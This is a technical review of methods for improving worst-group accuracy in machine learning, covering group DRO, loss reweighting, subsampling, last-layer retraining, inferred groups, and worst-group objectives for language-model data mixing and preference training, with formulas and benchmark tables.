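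The main comparison in 2020 used reweighting by group. LaBonte and colleagues instead describe the 2020 networks as trained on the average loss with unbalanced classes, which would put the 2020 results in direct conflict with those of 2021. The collapse of upsampling and class reweighting during long training runs agrees with what happened to the large reweighted networks in the 2020 comparison.

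### How general the failure of weights is

Zhai and colleagues use the term generalized reweighting for every method that, like reweighting and group DRO, works only by weighting the training losses. They proved that such methods end at the same linear model as average training, assuming the training loss reaches zero. They also proved that, with a squared loss, it does reach zero if the inputs are linearly independent, the training steps are small, and every example's weight settles at a value above zero.

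Group DRO can meet the last condition. A group's weight depends on the sum of its past losses, so if the losses shrink fast enough for that sum to stay finite, the weights stop changing before any reaches zero. This happened in Zhai and colleagues' experiment with six handwritten digits. CVaR may not meet the condition, because it gives no weight to examples below its threshold, but the theorem still applies to any run in which the training loss reaches zero.

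For neural networks, the proof relies on each parameter of a very wide network hardly changing during training. The network's output is then almost a linear function of the changes in its parameters, so the argument for linear models also applies. The approximation error shrinks at least as fast as the network's width to the power −1/4. At that rate, a network must be 16 times as wide to halve the error.

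Classification is harder to analyze because the usual loss approaches zero only as the scores grow without limit. For linear classifiers, Zhai and colleagues extended the earlier result on fixed weights to changing ones. They showed that if the parameters converge in direction and no weight fades to zero, they converge to the direction of the maximum-margin classifier. They could not extend this to wide networks trained without a penalty, because the parameters keep growing until the linear approximation fails. For wide networks with the usual classification loss, their proof therefore covers only training with an L2 penalty too weak to prevent a nearly perfect fit.

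A small example shows why a weak penalty doesn't help. Suppose a linear model starts from zero and trains with a squared loss on two examples, whose inputs are perpendicular and have length 1. Each has a target of 1. If example *i* has weight $q_i$ and the penalty has strength μ, the trained model's output on that example is

$$\frac{q_i}{q_i+\mu}$$

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and μ = 0.001, the outputs are 0.999 and 0.990, so the weights hardly matter. Raising μ to 0.1 changes the outputs to 0.9 and 0.5, so the weights matter but the fit is much worse. The μ needed for the weights to matter depends on the scale of the inputs. On the six digits, all methods still reached the same parameters at μ = 0.1 but not at μ = 10.

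Since the training examples and starting parameters determine the final model, Zhai and colleagues suggest collecting more data or starting from a better pretrained model, which is consistent with Pham and colleagues' results. Zhai and colleagues also suggest changing the loss function.

### Losses that keep the weights effective

Under the usual loss, a weight acts like a constant offset to an example's score, which matters less and less as scores grow. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, proposed a polynomially-tailed loss, which falls off as a power of the score instead of exponentially. Let *z* be an example's score, counted as positive in the correct direction. Above a chosen threshold β, the loss is

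$$\ell(z)=\frac{1}{(z-\beta+1)^{\alpha}}$$

Here α controls how fast the loss falls and is unrelated to the α of CVaR. With α = 1, multiplying the loss by 256 is like dividing a large score by 256. This change is proportional, so it doesn't fade as scores grow.

The classifier with one input, a positive example at *x* = 1 and a negative example at *x* = −1, shows the difference. When the positive example has a weight of 256 and the loss is exponential, the boundary keeps drifting back toward 0. Under the polynomial loss with α = 1, Wang and colleagues' theorem implies that training approaches the slope *a* and offset *b* that minimize

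$$\frac{256}{a+b}+\frac{1}{a-b}$$

for a fixed value of *a*² + *b*². At the minimum, the first example's score is 6.3 times the second's, and 6.3 is the cube root of 256. The boundary therefore settles at −0.73 however long training lasts.

The cube root also means the weights must be larger than a developer might expect. Wang and colleagues studied data with two classes, one τ times as large as the other. They proved that a weight of about τ³ on the smaller class can bring the error on a balanced test set toward zero as the data grow, whatever the imbalance. For a ratio of 10 to 1, the weight is about 1,000. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier's error stays at 1/8 or more if the imbalance is severe enough.

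Another approach changes the scores before calculating the loss. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) introduced the vector-scaling (VS) loss, which for an example in group *g* with score *z* is

$$\omega_g\log\!\left(1+e^{-\Delta_g z+\iota_g}\right)$$

Only the factor $\Delta_g$ keeps its effect as scores grow. Behnia and colleagues analyzed this loss. They also showed that with enough features, the classifier gives every training example in group *g* a score proportional to $1/\Delta_g$. Their proof requires more features than the square of the number of training examples, which is about 23 million for a dataset the size of Waterbirds.

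Wang and colleagues compared these losses on 2% of CelebA, in which 33 of 3,255 training pictures showed blond men. They trained ResNet50 networks without strong regularization until the networks fit every training picture. The test set had equal numbers of pictures from each group. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with standard errors over ten runs in parentheses.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
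|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 79.6 (1.2) | 43.1 (2.9) |
| Usual loss, reweighting | 79.3 (0.4) | 43.1 (2.9) |
| VS loss | 82.6 (0.7) | 51.3 (1.5) |
| Polynomial loss, enlarged weights | 82.4 (0.8) | 53.3 (1.5) |
| Group DRO, usual loss | 84.8 (0.9) | 60.4 (2.4) |
| Group DRO, VS loss | 83.2 (0.9) | 58.2 (2.0) |
| Group DRO, polynomial loss | 86.7 (1.1) | 66.5 (1.9) |
| Usual loss, subsampling by group | 82.3 (3.2) | 72.1 (8.6) |

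Reweighting had no effect with the usual loss, as the theory predicts. The new losses improved worst-group accuracy by 8 to 10 points, and combining the polynomial loss with group DRO improved it by 23 points. Subsampling had the highest worst-group accuracy, although it left only 132 pictures to train on. Its results varied so much between runs that its lead over the best group DRO version could be chance.

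Group DRO with the usual loss gained 17 points without strong regularization, whereas in 2019 it had gained nothing on the full CelebA dataset. The gain doesn't contradict Zhai and colleagues' theory, which describes the result of training for unlimited time. A network can classify every training picture correctly long before then, while the group weights still have some effect.

These losses also need careful tuning. On a set of cat and dog pictures with ten times as many cats as dogs, the VS loss reached 58.6% accuracy with settings in the range its inventors recommended and 69.3% after a wider search. The polynomial loss reached 67.3%, and the usual loss with reweighting reached 57.8%.

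### Weights based on held-out data

Once a model fits its training data, the training losses that group DRO relies on no longer show which group has a high error on new cases. Martinez Gil, Bertran and Sapiro (2024), in *Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers*, set the weights from separate data. Their method, Bi-level GDRO, alternates between two steps:

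1. Measure each group's error rate on held-out examples, and update the group weights as in group DRO, with these error rates in place of the training losses.
2. Train the model on the training examples with the new weights.

A group with no training error and a 40% held-out error therefore keeps gaining weight. But better weights don't help if the model eventually ignores them, so Martinez Gil and colleagues also change the loss. If an example's score *u* is on the correct side, they replace it with

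$$u\left[1-\left(1-e^{-\tau u}\right)\left(1-\frac{1}{q}\right)\right]$$

where *q* is the current weight of the example's group and τ controls how quickly the change takes effect. For large scores this is close to *u*/*q*. If a difficult group has a weight of 0.5 and an easy one has 0.05, the difficult group's scores must be ten times as high to reach the same loss. The VS loss works in a similar way, but its factors are fixed in advance, while these follow the held-out errors.

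On Waterbirds and on Adult, a dataset of census records, Bi-level GDRO had a lower worst-group error than group DRO, especially late in training. The changed loss lowered the error further. Neither version relied on early stopping or a penalty on the parameters.

The theoretical guarantees are weaker than these results. The convergence proof assumes that, for any group weights, training finds a model whose weighted held-out error is close to the lowest possible. Overfitting could make that assumption false. How well the held-out errors represent new cases also depends on the size of the smallest held-out group. With four groups and 133 held-out examples in the smallest (as many as the Waterbirds validation set has of waterbirds on land), the bound at 95% confidence allows the worst-group error on new cases to be 13 percentage points higher than the held-out estimate, even if the developer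 could draw fresh examples every round.

### When strong regularization is necessary

The case for strong regularization is clearest when a developer uses the usual classification loss, relies on reweighting or group DRO, and would otherwise train until the model fits nearly every example. Even then, the 2% CelebA test shows that group DRO can keep some of its benefit after the model fits the training data perfectly. An added penalty isn't needed for models that cannot fit all their training data, for short fine-tuning runs, or when subsampling is used.

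There is less evidence that changing the loss can replace a regularization penalty. Wang and colleagues excluded strongly regularized group DRO from their main comparison, so that comparison doesn't test this. When they allowed early stopping with ordinary reweighting, the polynomial loss lost its advantage on CelebA: its average accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 84.9% for the usual loss.

Two recent methods automate part of the tuning. *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) and *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) both use a setting that limits how unequal group DRO's weights can become, and evaluate the resulting model by its worst-group loss on validation data. The first also applies group DRO only to the final linear layer, where the loss is convex, and uses the validation loss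 to train the rest of the network.

Such methods still need validation data with group labels and enough examples from each group. CelebA's validation set has only 182 blond men. An accuracy of 88% on them has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, so neither a person nor an algorithm can reliably choose between settings whose accuracies differ by a point or two.

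## Balanced data, last-layer retraining and missing group labels, from 2021

Careful tuning removes much of group DRO's lead over simpler methods. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared group DRO with balancing the data by subsampling and by reweighting, each by class and by group. The reweighting draws examples from the small classes or groups more often. The paper also tested average training and the method for unlabelled groups from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

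The researchers tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, with five runs per combination. For each method, they kept the settings and epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
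| Average training | No | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class subsampling | No | 82.4 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Class reweighting | No | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

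Among the methods that used group labels in training, group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI. On the other datasets, the differences were within the variation between runs, and group subsampling took about 5 minutes per epoch instead of 39.

MultiNLI differs from the other datasets because its misleading pattern is mild. Only 7% of the training pairs contain a negation, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling to the size of the smallest group leaves 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs, and the loss of data outweighs the benefit of balance. Group DRO can correct for a mild pattern without discarding data.

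Average training also did much better here than in earlier work, with a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with the 63.7% that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues had reported. A method's published gain over average training therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers tuned the baseline.

### Group labels matter most for choosing a model

Idrissi and colleagues then chose settings by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. Mean worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Group DRO fell from 80.5% to 65.6%, below the 73.5% that average training reached when the model was chosen using group labels. A developer who can label only a few thousand examples should therefore label validation data first.

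They also restricted the choice to models trained with a weak L2 penalty and no early stopping. Group subsampling lost 1.5 points, while the other methods lost between 6.5 and 12. This agrees with the theory that example weights lose their effect as a model fits its training data, whereas discarding examples changes which classifiers fit the data.

Reweighting with early stopping partly resembles subsampling. In one epoch on CelebA, group reweighting draws about 40,700 pictures from each group. The network trains on each picture of a blond man about 29 times on average, but on only about 44% of the pictures in the two largest groups. After three epochs it has trained on more than 80% of them, so the resemblance is weaker.

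### Why discarding data can help

More data normally improves a classifier, so the success of subsampling needs an explanation. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues explained it in 2020 by how much a model has to memorize. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) found another reason in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, which applies even when the inputs contain no noise that could identify individual examples.

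They studied the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary depends only on the outermost examples of each class. A larger sample usually contains more extreme examples. Suppose 10,000 majority examples scatter around −4 and 100 minority examples around +4, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 10,000 lies on average 3.85 above its center, and the lowest of the 100 lies 2.51 below its own. The boundary is halfway between them:

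$$\frac{(-4+3.85)+(4-2.51)}{2}=0.67$$

A boundary at 0.67 is too close to the minority and misclassifies 0.043% of new minority examples, about 14 times as many as a boundary at 0. Discarding 9,900 majority examples moves the boundary back to 0 on average.

The benefit depends on the tails of the distribution. If each class were spread uniformly over a fixed interval, 100 examples would already span almost all of it, so discarding the other 9,900 would not help. The paper's abstract attributes the effect to "heavy tails", but its theorems cover distributions such as the normal, which statisticians usually call light-tailed. The theorems require only that the largest of many draws lie well beyond the largest of a few.

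When the groups rather than the classes are unequal in size, the direction of the boundary changes. The majority and minority groups of one class can be modeled as two round clouds of examples whose centers differ because of the misleading attribute. If the majority's cloud is wide enough to enclose the minority's, none of the outermost examples belong to the minority, so the minority cannot affect the boundary. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that the classifier then approaches the one that would be best if the minority did not exist, and that subsampling gives a lower worst-group error.

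Enclosure requires the difference in radius to exceed the distance between the centers. With 10,000 and 100 normally distributed examples, the difference is about 1.3 standard deviations, so the theorem covers only misleading attributes that shift the inputs by less than that. It does not cover the strong misleading features that did the most harm in the 2020 simulation.

On real data, Chaudhuri and colleagues reduced the output of a trained ResNet50 to four numbers per image and fitted linear classifiers to them. Balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. The explanation requires that the numbers not be uniformly distributed, and they did not look uniform. However, the experiment did not vary the tails of the distribution to test whether they caused the gain.

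### Retraining only the last layer

A network such as ResNet50 turns a picture into a list of 2,048 numbers, called features, and its last layer multiplies them by weights to produce a score for each class. A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land might lack features for recognizing the bird, or it might have them but give the background too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that the problem is mostly in the last layer's weights.

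A ResNet50 trained on Waterbirds to minimize average loss had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on images with the original backgrounds and 93.7% on images with plain grey ones. With every minority picture removed from the training data, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the misleading backgrounds had hardly reduced what the other networks learned about birds.

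Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, has four steps:

1. Train the whole network to minimize average loss, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Take held-out examples with group labels and subsample them until all groups are equally large.
4. Fit a new last layer to the features of these examples, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights.

The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, so a balanced set contains only 532 pictures. A linear classifier with 2,048 features could fit them perfectly. The penalty prevents this by setting many weights to zero, and its strength is the only setting to tune. To use more of the data, Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the fit on ten random balanced sets and averaged the weights.

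The next table compares their worst-group accuracy, in percent, with figures that they took from earlier papers for Just Train Twice and group DRO.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

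Without using group labels for the training set, last-layer retraining roughly matched group DRO except on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy was 0.7 to 4.9 points lower than that of training to minimize average loss. Once the features are available, retraining takes minutes on a single GPU, even for a dataset of 1.2 million images.

Pretraining on ImageNet may already have taught these networks to recognize birds. To test networks without that advantage, Kirichenko and colleagues built pictures with the object to classify in the bottom half and a handwritten 0 or 1, which was easy to learn but misleading, in the top half. When the 0 or 1 matched the object's class in 95% or 99% of training pictures, a refitted last layer came close to the best possible accuracy. When it always matched, the original networks got every picture in the worst group wrong. Refitting still worked well if the object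 was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a photographed car or truck. A network may therefore fail to learn a difficult feature if an easy one always gives the right answer during training.

Last-layer retraining has a similar limit on ImageNet classifiers, which tend to classify an object by its texture when texture and shape conflict. Retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%.

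The last layer should be refitted on examples the network has not trained on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, fitted last layers to the same frozen networks with balanced data from either the training or the validation set. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8% with training data and 92.5% with validation data. On CelebA, it was 87.6% with training data and 89.4% with validation data. They link the larger gap on Waterbirds to its smallest training group, which has 56 pictures compared with CelebA's 1,387. Group size can't be the whole explanation, because CelebA's validation set has only 182 blond men and still gave the better result. A network that has memorized its training pictures probably computes different features for them than for new pictures.

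### The best weights for the last layer

Balancing by subsampling discards labelled examples, which are scarce in a validation set. Weighting the loss would keep them all, and it can work here because a last layer with few useful features usually can't fit every example.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated the weight that makes the error equal in two classes. Their model assumes a squared loss, normally distributed features and more examples than features. Let $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ be the shares of the minority and majority classes, and let δ be the number of features divided by the number of examples. The weight on minority examples should be

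$$\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}$$

The first term is the usual weight, the ratio of the class sizes. The second grows as examples become scarce. If the minority makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per feature, the usual weight is 4 and the best weight is 7.

In one of their examples with these proportions, the formulas give a minority error of 9.4% without weights and 9.1% with subsampling. With a weight of 4 or 7, the error is between 5.5% and 5.7%. Weighting the loss therefore matters much more in this case than the exact weight.

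The formula has a solution only if δ is less than $2\pi_+$, so the minority needs more than half as many examples as there are features. With fewer, the minority's error stays higher however large its weight. Real networks need fewer examples than this suggests, because most of their features carry little information. On a CelebA task, Stromberg and colleagues found that three dimensions captured 99% of the variation. With 20 examples for retraining, a weight above the class ratio considerably reduced the worst-class error, as predicted. With 1,000 examples, the class ratio was still not the best weight, perhaps because the validation and test pictures differed slightly. The theory covers classes, not groups, so it does not directly give the right weights for the four groups of Waterbirds.

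### Using a model's errors to find the groups

If nobody has labelled the groups in the training data, a model's own mistakes can help to find them. A network that trains only briefly tends to learn the misleading pattern first, so its errors include many minority examples. Just Train Twice uses this in four steps:

1. Train a model for a limited number of epochs to minimize average loss.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
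3. Copy each of them a chosen number of times into the training data.
4. Train a new model on the enlarged dataset.

On Waterbirds, the errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These pictures made up 19.1% of the errors but only 1.2% of the training data. The method raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% with average training to 86.7% on Waterbirds, and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Across four datasets, it closed 75% of the gap between average training and group DRO.

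When Liu and colleagues replaced each error with a random example from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The method therefore works mainly by giving more weight to certain groups, and which examples it finds within those groups matters little.

CVaR also upweights difficult examples, but it reselects them at every step. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among the selected examples fluctuated between 1% and 10%, and CVaR reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.9%. When Liu and colleagues updated Just Train Twice's error set every 10 epochs, its worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1%, while updating it every 50 epochs gave 88.6%. Keeping the error set fixed for a long time seems to let the second model learn from the difficult groups before the weights shift to other examples.

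The method still relies on group labels for tuning. The length of the first training run has to be right, because a model that trains for too long fits every training example and leaves no errors to collect. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. Training on the average loss did better on both datasets when they tuned it with group labels.

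A small labelled set can be enough. Worst-group accuracy was 86.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), but fell to 76.0% with a twentieth.

Idrissi and colleagues, who tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, got less favorable results for Just Train Twice. It clearly beat average training only on CivilComments, and class reweighting, which is simpler, had a higher mean accuracy.

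### Inferred groups and learned settings in 2026

ProME infers groups from the network's features during training. It compares each example's features with the average features of each class. An example that resembles the other class nearly as much as its own probably conflicts with the misleading pattern. The method puts the half of the examples that least resemble their own class in one group and the rest in another, then penalizes differences in loss between the two groups.

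Splitting the data in half can at most double the minority's share. Waterbirds has 240 training pictures with a conflicting background, 5% of the total. Even if all of them fell into the same half, they would make up only 10% of it.

The developer then refits the last layer of several saved versions of the network on balanced validation data and keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy. Wang and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. The mean is 87.0%, compared with 83.8% for ordinary last-layer retraining and 83.4% for group DRO. The figures for other methods come from their original papers, so differences in tuning may account for part of the gain.

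Their controlled tests suggest that most of the benefit came from refitting the last layer with labelled groups, and that the inferred groups contributed little. On Waterbirds, four ways of inferring or using the groups gave worst-group accuracies that differed by 12.2 points before the last layer was refitted and by only 1.25 points afterward. The version without a penalty for unequal losses did as well as the standard one. On CivilComments, the spread shrank from about 10 points to 0.3.

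XRM uses no group labels, even for validation. It trains two classifiers on separate parts of the training data, infers groups from the examples they classify worst, and runs group DRO. Wang and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy as 88.1% on Waterbirds, 89.1% on CelebA and 72.2% on CivilComments, about as good as group DRO with true labels. Group labels are therefore not always needed when the misleading pattern is strong enough to show up in the classifiers' errors.

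Bilevel optimization makes fuller use of a small labelled set by tuning group DRO's settings on the worst-group validation loss. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* also uses that loss to train most of the network and a second model that estimates how likely each training example is to belong to each group. Training adjusts this second model to produce whatever estimates most reduce the classifier's worst-group validation loss, so it does not have to predict the groups accurately.

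### Unnamed groups, small groups and missing errors

A labeled group can contain a subgroup that has no label. In a CelebA test from the bilevel method's paper, the blond men in the training and validation data all lacked glasses, while those in the test data all wore them. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.2%, compared with 88.9% on the ordinary test. Retraining the last layer on balanced training data gave 65.5%.

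The bilevel method reached 82.8% when it also protected against small changes in each example's features and learned how large those changes should be for each group. It had an advantage over group DRO, because it trained most of the network on the validation loss, while group DRO used the validation data only for tuning. The test group is also small, as CelebA's test set has only about 180 blond men, with or without glasses. The bilevel method's accuracy was below 60% on comments in which the minority group had changed in a similar way. Protection against small changes can help with an unnamed group that resembles a named one, but it gives no assurance about very different groups.

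A group can also have too few examples to measure the model's error on it reliably. If a model makes no errors on five held-out examples, its true error on the group could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the error is below 1% takes 299 examples without a mistake. The error bound for the bilevel method likewise depends on the size of the smallest group. Inferring groups for the training data does not solve this problem, because the developer still has to check the result on true members of the group.

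The hardest case is a rare behavior that causes no errors in training, because there are then no misclassified examples for Just Train Twice to upweight and no high-loss group for group DRO to upweight. For example, the Waterbirds network trained without minority pictures could classify all its training data by the background, and its worst-group accuracy of 38.4% showed up only on test pictures from the missing groups. Its features would have supported a much better classifier, but finding one takes examples in which bird and background conflict. Similarly, if a grader accepts a false answer as correct, training records a success, and none of these methods would give that answer more weight.

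## Worst-group objectives in language-model training, from 2019

Language models learn from many kinds of text, and the most common kinds dominate the average loss. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) showed that adding one kind of text can make a model worse at another. They measured performance by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per word, so lower is better. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When they added enough news sentences to make up 90% of the training data, the perplexity on reviews rose to 43.

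### Topics and the difficulty of the text

Ordinary CVaR made the problem worse when Oren and colleagues applied it to individual sentences. At α = 20%, the perplexity on reviews rose above 80, because the hardest fifth of the sentences can consist of garbled text that no real user would write. Oren and colleagues therefore sorted the sentences into ten topics with a standard clustering method and let the adversary change only the topics' proportions, which they called topic CVaR.

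Some text is also harder to predict than other text, however good the model. Suppose a model has an average loss of 4.2 on news and 3.6 on reviews, and the lowest losses that any model could reach are 4.1 and 3.0. A worst-group objective on the raw losses prioritizes news, where the model can improve by only 0.1, over reviews, where it can improve by 0.6. Topic CVaR avoids this by subtracting a baseline from each loss. Write $L_z(\theta)$ for the model's average loss on topic *z*, $H_z$ for the lowest achievable loss on it, and $p_z$ for its share of the training data. The objective is

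$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_z q_z\big(L_z(\theta)-H_z\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad q_z\le\frac{p_z}{\alpha}$$

where the weights $q_z$ are non-negative and add up to one.

Nobody knows the true values of $H_z$, so Oren and colleagues estimated them with a bigram model, which predicts each word only from the word before it. This model's losses are much higher than the true values, but an error of the same size for every topic does not change which topic is worst.

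During training, the algorithm ranks the topics by how far their past losses exceeded the baseline. Starting with the worst, it gives each topic as much weight as the limit allows until the weights add up to one. With α = 20%, if the worst topic has a 10% share and the next has a 20% share, each gets a weight of one half and the others get none. Because these weights can change abruptly, Oren and colleagues stabilized training by averaging the losses over recent steps, never setting α below 20%, and leaving every topic at least a tenth of its usual weight.

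On the mixture with 10% reviews, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, about half of the increase caused by adding news. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. Without the baseline, training concentrated almost entirely on news, and the model did badly on reviews.

This protection made predictions of common news sentences worse than under average training. When the training data contained only reviews, topic CVaR with α = 20% had a perplexity about 2 points higher than average training.

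### Setting data proportions with a small model

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to choose training data instead of to train the final model. Developers often set the proportions of web pages, books, code and other sources by intuition, or by training many models and comparing them. DoReMi needs only two small models:

1. Train a small reference model in the usual way on some starting proportions.
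2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, with group DRO. Each source is a group, and its loss is the amount by which the proxy's loss exceeds the reference model's.
3. Average the group weights over all the training steps and discard the proxy.
4. Train the large model in the usual way on data drawn in these average proportions.

The reference model plays the same role as the bigram model in topic CVaR. If both small models predict a source badly, DoReMi treats it as inherently hard and gives it little weight. But the reference model may do badly on a source because it trained on too little of it, and the difference in losses does not distinguish these cases. Repeating the procedure with a reference model trained on the new proportions may partly correct this. On one dataset, a single round did about as well as equal proportions, and a second round matched the performance of proportions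 that earlier researchers had tuned on the evaluation tasks.

The main experiment used the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. Xie and colleagues trained two models with 280 million parameters to set the proportions of the sources, then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the reweighted data. The two small training runs took 8% as much computation as the large one. The share of general web pages from Common Crawl rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of scientific papers from ArXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%.

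The large model had a lower loss on all 22 sources, including ArXiv, than a model of the same size trained on the original proportions. Its average accuracy on five language tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher, and it reached the other model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable text, and few of very unpredictable text, where it can do little better than spread its guesses widely. Training on more text of medium difficulty could then improve the model on the other two kinds as well.

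The large model minimizes an ordinary average loss, so DoReMi gives no guarantee about the model's loss on its worst source. The worst-source loss still fell from 1.71 to 1.46 per token, about as much as the average loss across sources.

### Whether the proportions transfer

The benefit to the large model depended on the size of the proxy. The table gives the per-token loss of 8-billion-parameter models.

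| Proportions | Worst source | Average over sources |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| From a 70-million-parameter proxy | 1.63 | 1.53 |
| From a 150-million-parameter proxy | 1.56 | 1.52 |
| From a 280-million-parameter proxy | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| From a 1-billion-parameter proxy | 1.58 | 1.54 |

Group DRO trained the largest proxy poorly, so it was not the best guide even though it was closest in size to the final model. Its loss on its worst source was 2.11, compared with 1.94 for a model of the same size trained in the usual way. When Xie and colleagues trained a new model of that size on data resampled in the proxy's proportions, its worst-source loss was 1.92. They suspect that resampling the data works better than weighting the loss, as the proxy does. The largest proxy also favored a different collection of web pages, OpenWebText, over Common Crawl, so DoReMi can arrive at quite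 different proportions from the same data.

*Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) independently tested DoReMi's proportions by training models with 1 billion parameters on the Pile, and the proportions did not perform as well as published. One possible reason is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Xie and colleagues used a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, while the later experiments used 50,000. The tokenizer affects how many tokens each source contains, so the same percentages can mean different amounts of text. The result is a reason not to copy published proportions into a different training setup, but because the tokenizers differed, the test doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

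Researchers have continued to compare new methods with DoReMi. *AutoScale* (2024) reran it with 120-million-parameter models, two sets of starting proportions and several training lengths. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) includes it in a comparison with a much larger difference in model size, from a 1-million-parameter proxy to a 1-billion-parameter final model.

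### Preferences that differ between groups

In preference training, groups can differ in what they want as well as in how hard their data are to learn. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied a worst-group objective to direct preference optimization (DPO), which tunes a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model.

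Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives response *y* to prompt *x*, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the model before preference training. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, DPO uses the margin

$$h_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

The margin is positive if training has made the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Group Robust Preference Optimization minimizes the highest average DPO loss of any group:

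$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim P_g}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta)\big]$$

Here $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$, and the constant β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. The prompt *x* includes the name or a description of the group, so the model can answer differently for different people.

Ramesh and colleagues proved that if the reward function is fixed and the model can represent any response probabilities, the policy that is best on average is also best for the worst group. Such a model could learn the best answers for each group separately, so the worst-group objective can make a difference only when something forces a compromise between groups, such as limited data or shared parameters.

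The algorithm resembles group DRO, but it draws examples in proportion to group size and scales up the losses of small groups to compensate. For convex losses, it has the same proven convergence rate as group DRO. This guarantee covers fine-tuning the last layer but not a whole language model.

The first experiments used two artificial groups and 300 comparisons. When the groups differed in both size and difficulty, the method had a clearly lower worst-group loss than ordinary training or fixed weights based on group size. Its advantage over fixed weights was smaller when the groups differed only in size.

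Ramesh and colleagues then tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. The preferred response was the option that most people in the country had chosen, and the rejected response was a random other option. They used a version of the method with a squared loss. Over five runs, it lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the country where the model did worst, and narrowed the gap between countries. Most of the additional weight went to the two countries for which the model had been least accurate before preference training.

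The protection does not cover people who disagree with the most common view in their own country. If 40% of respondents choose one option and 30% choose each of the other two, the training data always record the first option as preferred.

### One reward model for divided groups

MaxMin-RLHF, also from 2024, learns a separate reward model for each group. According to Ramesh and colleagues, it then tunes the language model to maximize the reward of the worst-off group.

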